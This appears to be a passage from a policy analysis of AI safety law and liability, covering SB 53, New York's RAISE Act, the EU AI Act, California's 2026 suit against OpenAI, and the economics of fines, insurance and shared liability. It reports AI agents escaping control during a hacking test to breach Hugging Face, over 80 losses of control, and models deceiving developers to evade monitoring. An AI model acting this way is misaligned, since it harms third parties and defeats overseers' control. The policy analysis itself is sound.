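The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that build models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs in training. Most of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, borrows these definitions almost word for word. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

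| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties in advance | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a filing every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and its hardware from attack |
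| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

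Companies can follow the European code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

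The European Commission can also order a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Neither American law lets a regulator halt a model because its safeguards are weak.

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Friedman (2025) warns in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a fixed size limit can miss dangerous models once developers can build smaller models with the same abilities. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its other models can still bring the company under SB 53, but the report the law requires with each new release applies only to models above that threshold. From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

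Under New York's law, large developers pay the running costs of the office that oversees them, so in years without an incident the office's budget depends less on whether legislators remember the last one.

### Safeguards that the company chooses

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, but the developer must follow its published framework, and the state can fine it for failing to.

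This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, since the state can enforce only commitments specific enough to break. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and it required the company to explain the change but not to keep the pledge.

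The law may have more effect through its rules on sharing information. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who manage catastrophic risks and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, two employees had warned executives about monitoring, and the team that noticed trouble in May 2026 never reached the people who handled the July incident. A quarterly summary might have come too late, because only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in.

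Compliance with California's law is already in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control.

Both states weakened their bills before finishing them. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in late changes, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes cuts of the same proportion in New York, where a first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million and a later one $30 million. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30%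 for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points out that how California applies its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Near misses that nobody has to report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

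- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evades control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
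- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Lawyers could argue about the fourth definition, since the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of deception. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the breach and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The late changes had limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

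As a result, a laboratory could discover that a thief had copied its best model and, under these two definitions, have no duty to tell either state until someone was hurt. Warning signs can alert regulators before anyone is hurt, but the definitions leave most of them out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it.

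### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. He had opened a formal investigation in September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of that month.

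California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two legal grounds. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it did so. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that an economist would call an externality.

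SB 53 does not stand in the way of such a suit, because its duties come on top of those in other laws.

#### Was the breach foreseeable?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual protections, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He adds that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

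This argument is much stronger for July, after several warning signs, than for May. A manager cannot infer from a general warning about AI hacking that one particular test will escape.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The significance of the total depends on when OpenAI learned of these episodes. If staff knew of most of them before July, the company kept testing despite dozens of warning signs. If they found them later by searching old records, the total is stronger evidence of weak monitoring than of reckless decisions.

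Bonta also writes that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, a July 19 alert about its own systems led to the discovery, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. A trial could settle which account is right.

#### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta asks the court for four things, as Xinhua lists them:

- orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance
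- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits that came from the violations

OpenAI responded that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, saying the company answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages.

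Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is common, but a common failing can still be unreasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. That was a negligence case, and Bonta is using different laws, but underinvestment is defined by the same comparison of cost and loss. OpenAI already used suitable monitors elsewhere in the company.

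The suit may also lead other laboratories to conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents or describe them vaguely, because OpenAI itself supplied the figure of more than 80 in Bonta's complaint.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across the United States, is also investigating. Reports of its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before California announced its subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had confirmed the subpoenas and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according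 to Axios, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which usually does not allow it to fine a company for a first offense. It can obtain an order, which may include years of outside audits, and seek fines if the company violates the order. The audits may affect safety budgets more than the fines do, because the company has to show its safeguards to auditors even in years when nothing goes wrong.

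### What each penalty adds to the reason to buy a safeguard

In the worked example, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points. The firm would bear $1 billion of the loss, so buying saves it an expected $15 million a year and it falls $5 million short. A penalty that follows an accident adds

1.5% × size of the penalty

to the yearly reason to buy. To close the gap, the penalty has to be at least $5 million ÷ 0.015, or about $333 million.

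| Penalty after an accident | Amount | Added reason to buy, per year |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $15,000 |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $45,000 |
| $2,500 for each of 80 violations by two defendants | $400,000 | $6,000 |
| 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $4.5 million |
| 3% of a $30 billion turnover | $900 million | $13.5 million |
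| Surrender of $300 million in profits | $300 million | $4.5 million |

Buying the safeguard saves the firm less than 0.1% of the safeguard's cost in expected California fines. Even if it guaranteed that the state would never fine the firm, removing the whole 2% risk, the expected saving would be only $20,000. The fines would change the firm's decision only if a single accident involved about 333 violations.

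The European fine grows with the company's turnover. If the fine is certain and at its maximum, it closes the gap once turnover passes about $11 billion. If the Commission has only a 50% chance of imposing it, turnover has to pass about $22 billion. The vetoed California bill would have come close to closing the gap for an expensive model, since a 30% penalty on $1 billion in computing costs is $300 million.

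The total owed under a penalty of $2,500 per violation is hard to predict because it depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Two defendants would owe $400,000 if the judge counted each loss of control, but $5 billion if the judge counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh and ordered the company to pay $344 million, or $1,250 for each. An appeals court later reduced the sum to $302 million. A manager who doesn't know whether the company could owe thousands or billions of dollars may well plan for the smaller amount.

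The effect of making a firm surrender profits depends on which profits the court counts. If the court takes only what the firm saved by skipping the safeguard, the firm would owe $60 million after three years. The chance of an accident in that time is about 6%, so the firm expects to give back roughly $3.5 million and would still come out more than $11 million ahead. Taking back a gain deters people only if they expect to be caught nearly every time. The remedy becomes strong if the court also takes the profits from releasing a product early, but those would be difficult to trace to the July tests because OpenAI never meant to sell one of the two models involved.

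#### Fines before an accident

All these figures assume that the penalty follows an accident, but a regulator that can fine a company for a missing safeguard can act before any accident happens. Suppose the European Commission had a one-in-ten chance each year of discovering that the firm lacked a required safeguard, and fined it $300 million. The expected fine would be $30 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. The same fine after an accident would add only $4.5 million a year to the firm's expected costs.

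If fines are capped at $1 million, a laboratory certain to be caught every year would still face at most $1 million a year. American legislators can't make up for small fines by inspecting more often unless they also let the regulator count each day or each unmonitored test as a separate violation. Texas did something similar by setting fines of up to $1 million a day for power plants that fail to prepare for winter.

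The arithmetic also holds only if the people who decide on the safeguard weigh the penalty. PG&E did not climb its towers to inspect them, even though it faced possible wildfire losses of billions of dollars in addition to fines.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because it leaves them free to find the best precautions. It is also cheaper to run, since courts handle only cases where harm has occurred, while regulators have to check everyone. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims may never sue, for instance because the harm is spread thinly or nobody can tell who caused it.

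Frontier laboratories fit both descriptions. They know far more about their models than any government does, and the technology changes faster than most rules, a mismatch Friedman calls the pacing problem. But the worst accidents could cost more than any laboratory owns, and the victims of an attack with a stolen model might never learn which company lost it. The cost of regulation matters less than in most industries because only a handful of companies are large enough to need close inspection.

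Shavell concluded that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone and that governments often do well to use both. Regulators can require the precautions they are able to judge and leave the rest to liability. The required minimum can then be lower than it would have to be under regulation alone, because liability gives companies some reason to exceed it.

By this reasoning, the current American laws have an odd emphasis. They require detailed documents from developers, which companies were already producing, but few precautions that an inspector could check. A regulator could check that monitoring software was running during a hacking test, or that staff had stopped a test after an alert they could not explain, without understanding how the model works. It would be much harder for a regulator to decide how much alignment research a laboratory should do, and liability gives the laboratory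 a reason to work that out for itself.

### The effect of publicity

A small fine may still matter if people hear about it. The economist Matthew Johnson tested this in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), using a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator. In 2009 the agency began issuing press releases about workplaces fined above a cutoff of roughly $40,000.

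Workplaces fined just above the cutoff for a press release are much like those fined just below it, so Johnson compared how other workplaces nearby behaved after each kind of fine. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of the one named, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers.

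This is good evidence that publicity can deter companies that have not themselves broken the law, but the effect may differ for AI laboratories. The press releases concerned ordinary hazards that a nearby employer could recognize and fix, such as missing guards on machines. They probably also alerted some employers to a risk of inspection they had not considered, while every frontier laboratory already follows news of its rivals. On the other hand, skilled AI researchers can change jobs easily, so their opinions may influence their employers more than most workers' opinions do. Anthropic reported three incidents in tests of its models nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. That timing is consistent with Johnson's finding, but one example cannot show that publicity was the reason.

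California and New York have given up much of the reputational pressure that disclosure can create. Both keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it does at INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. But INPO shares each plant's rating with the other plants' chief executives, and the state laws have no similar arrangement among AI companies.

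### Compulsory insurance

Liability cannot make a company account for losses it is unable to pay, as the reactor owners' case showed. Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. It has the added advantage that the company must pay a premium every year, even when no disaster occurs.

If the law required the firm in the worked example to insure the full $5 billion loss, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $25 million with it. Spending $20 million on the safeguard would save the firm $75 million a year in premiums, even in years without an accident. The safeguard would be worth buying even if the insurer passed on only a little over a quarter of that saving.

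If the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard works, it charges the same premium either way. The firm then has less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout says insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge careful clients less, leave part of each loss with the client, inspect, and refuse cover. Critics have documented insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, settled for box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information.

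Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, since market pressure already discourages companies from selling faulty products. He would therefore require it only of a few large developers and only for catastrophic risks. He would also forbid them to use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because then no outsider would be checking the company.

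Pricing is the hardest part of compulsory insurance for AI laboratories. If expert estimates of the yearly risk range from 0.1% to 5%, the premium for $5 billion of cover could be anywhere from $5 million to $250 million. Like nuclear insurers, AI insurers would have to rely on inspections instead of past losses, but AI laboratories are harder to inspect than reactors. Insurers might also be unwilling to sell that much cover, since a reactor site carries only $500 million of private liability insurance. Trout also considers the worry that governments would treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate.

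### Shared liability among laboratories

Friedman proposes that when one laboratory causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should cover the rest. His model is the American funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Each laboratory's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

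He sees four benefits. Victims would receive more. Laboratories would have a reason to watch one another, and they might share safety methods that currently bring them little profit because rivals can copy the methods. They would also make some safety decisions that regulators are too slow to make. Governments could add the scheme to other rules without replacing them. A legal exemption could remove the fear that cooperating would break competition law.

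The obvious objection is again moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money. This doesn't change the company's own incentive, because a judgment-proof firm already loses everything it has in a catastrophe and no more. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the others. He admits that letting a laboratory fail could be harmful if it were close to a safety breakthrough or if a less careful company bought its assets. Alternatives include having the others pay only above a fixed sum and treating their payments as loans to the responsible company.

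His formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a laboratory is rather than how careful, a weakness he does not discuss. If the pool collected $200 million a year in advance, a laboratory with a 20% share could save $10 million a year by shrinking until its share fell to 15%, but it would save nothing by turning on its monitors. To reward care, the formula would need an inspector's rating, which the nuclear arrangement has and AI laboratories lack.

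Shared liability also depends on courts finding the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. And the pool would be too small for the largest catastrophes. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than the leading laboratories could raise together.

### Clearer liability for catastrophic harm

Kierans and colleagues propose strengthening ordinary liability by settling in advance what a careful laboratory does. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's framework for managing AI risk, can carry legal weight because American courts already judge negligence by what was reasonable. More detailed standards and records would make it easier for a victim to show that a laboratory fell short, and for a careful laboratory to defend itself. Kierans and colleagues would also hold developers responsible when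 poor security lets someone else misuse a model, as the law does for nuclear operators. One of the four works at Hugging Face, although they wrote the paper before the breach.

Proving causation would remain difficult, because a victim of a cyberattack would have to identify the model, trace it to its developer and show that better security would have stopped the attacker. In early 2025, the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with fault and the duty of care. Organizations can also complete paperwork instead of taking care. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

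One proposal is to borrow another part of the nuclear law, a limit on liability for companies that a federal body certifies as meeting strict safety standards. Limiting every company's liability would weaken deterrence, but limiting it only for certified companies can strengthen their incentive to invest in safety. Suppose the firm in the worked example must have the safeguard to be certified, and certification halves its exposure to $500 million. Without the safeguard, its expected liability is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. With it, the figure is 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million. The limit therefore raises the yearly saving from the safeguard from $15 million to $17.5 million, which covers half of the firm's $5 million shortfall.

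The drawback is that victims could recover less from a certified company. The certifier would also have to be able to tell whether a safeguard works, and a laboratory certified without a working safeguard would face less liability than it does now.
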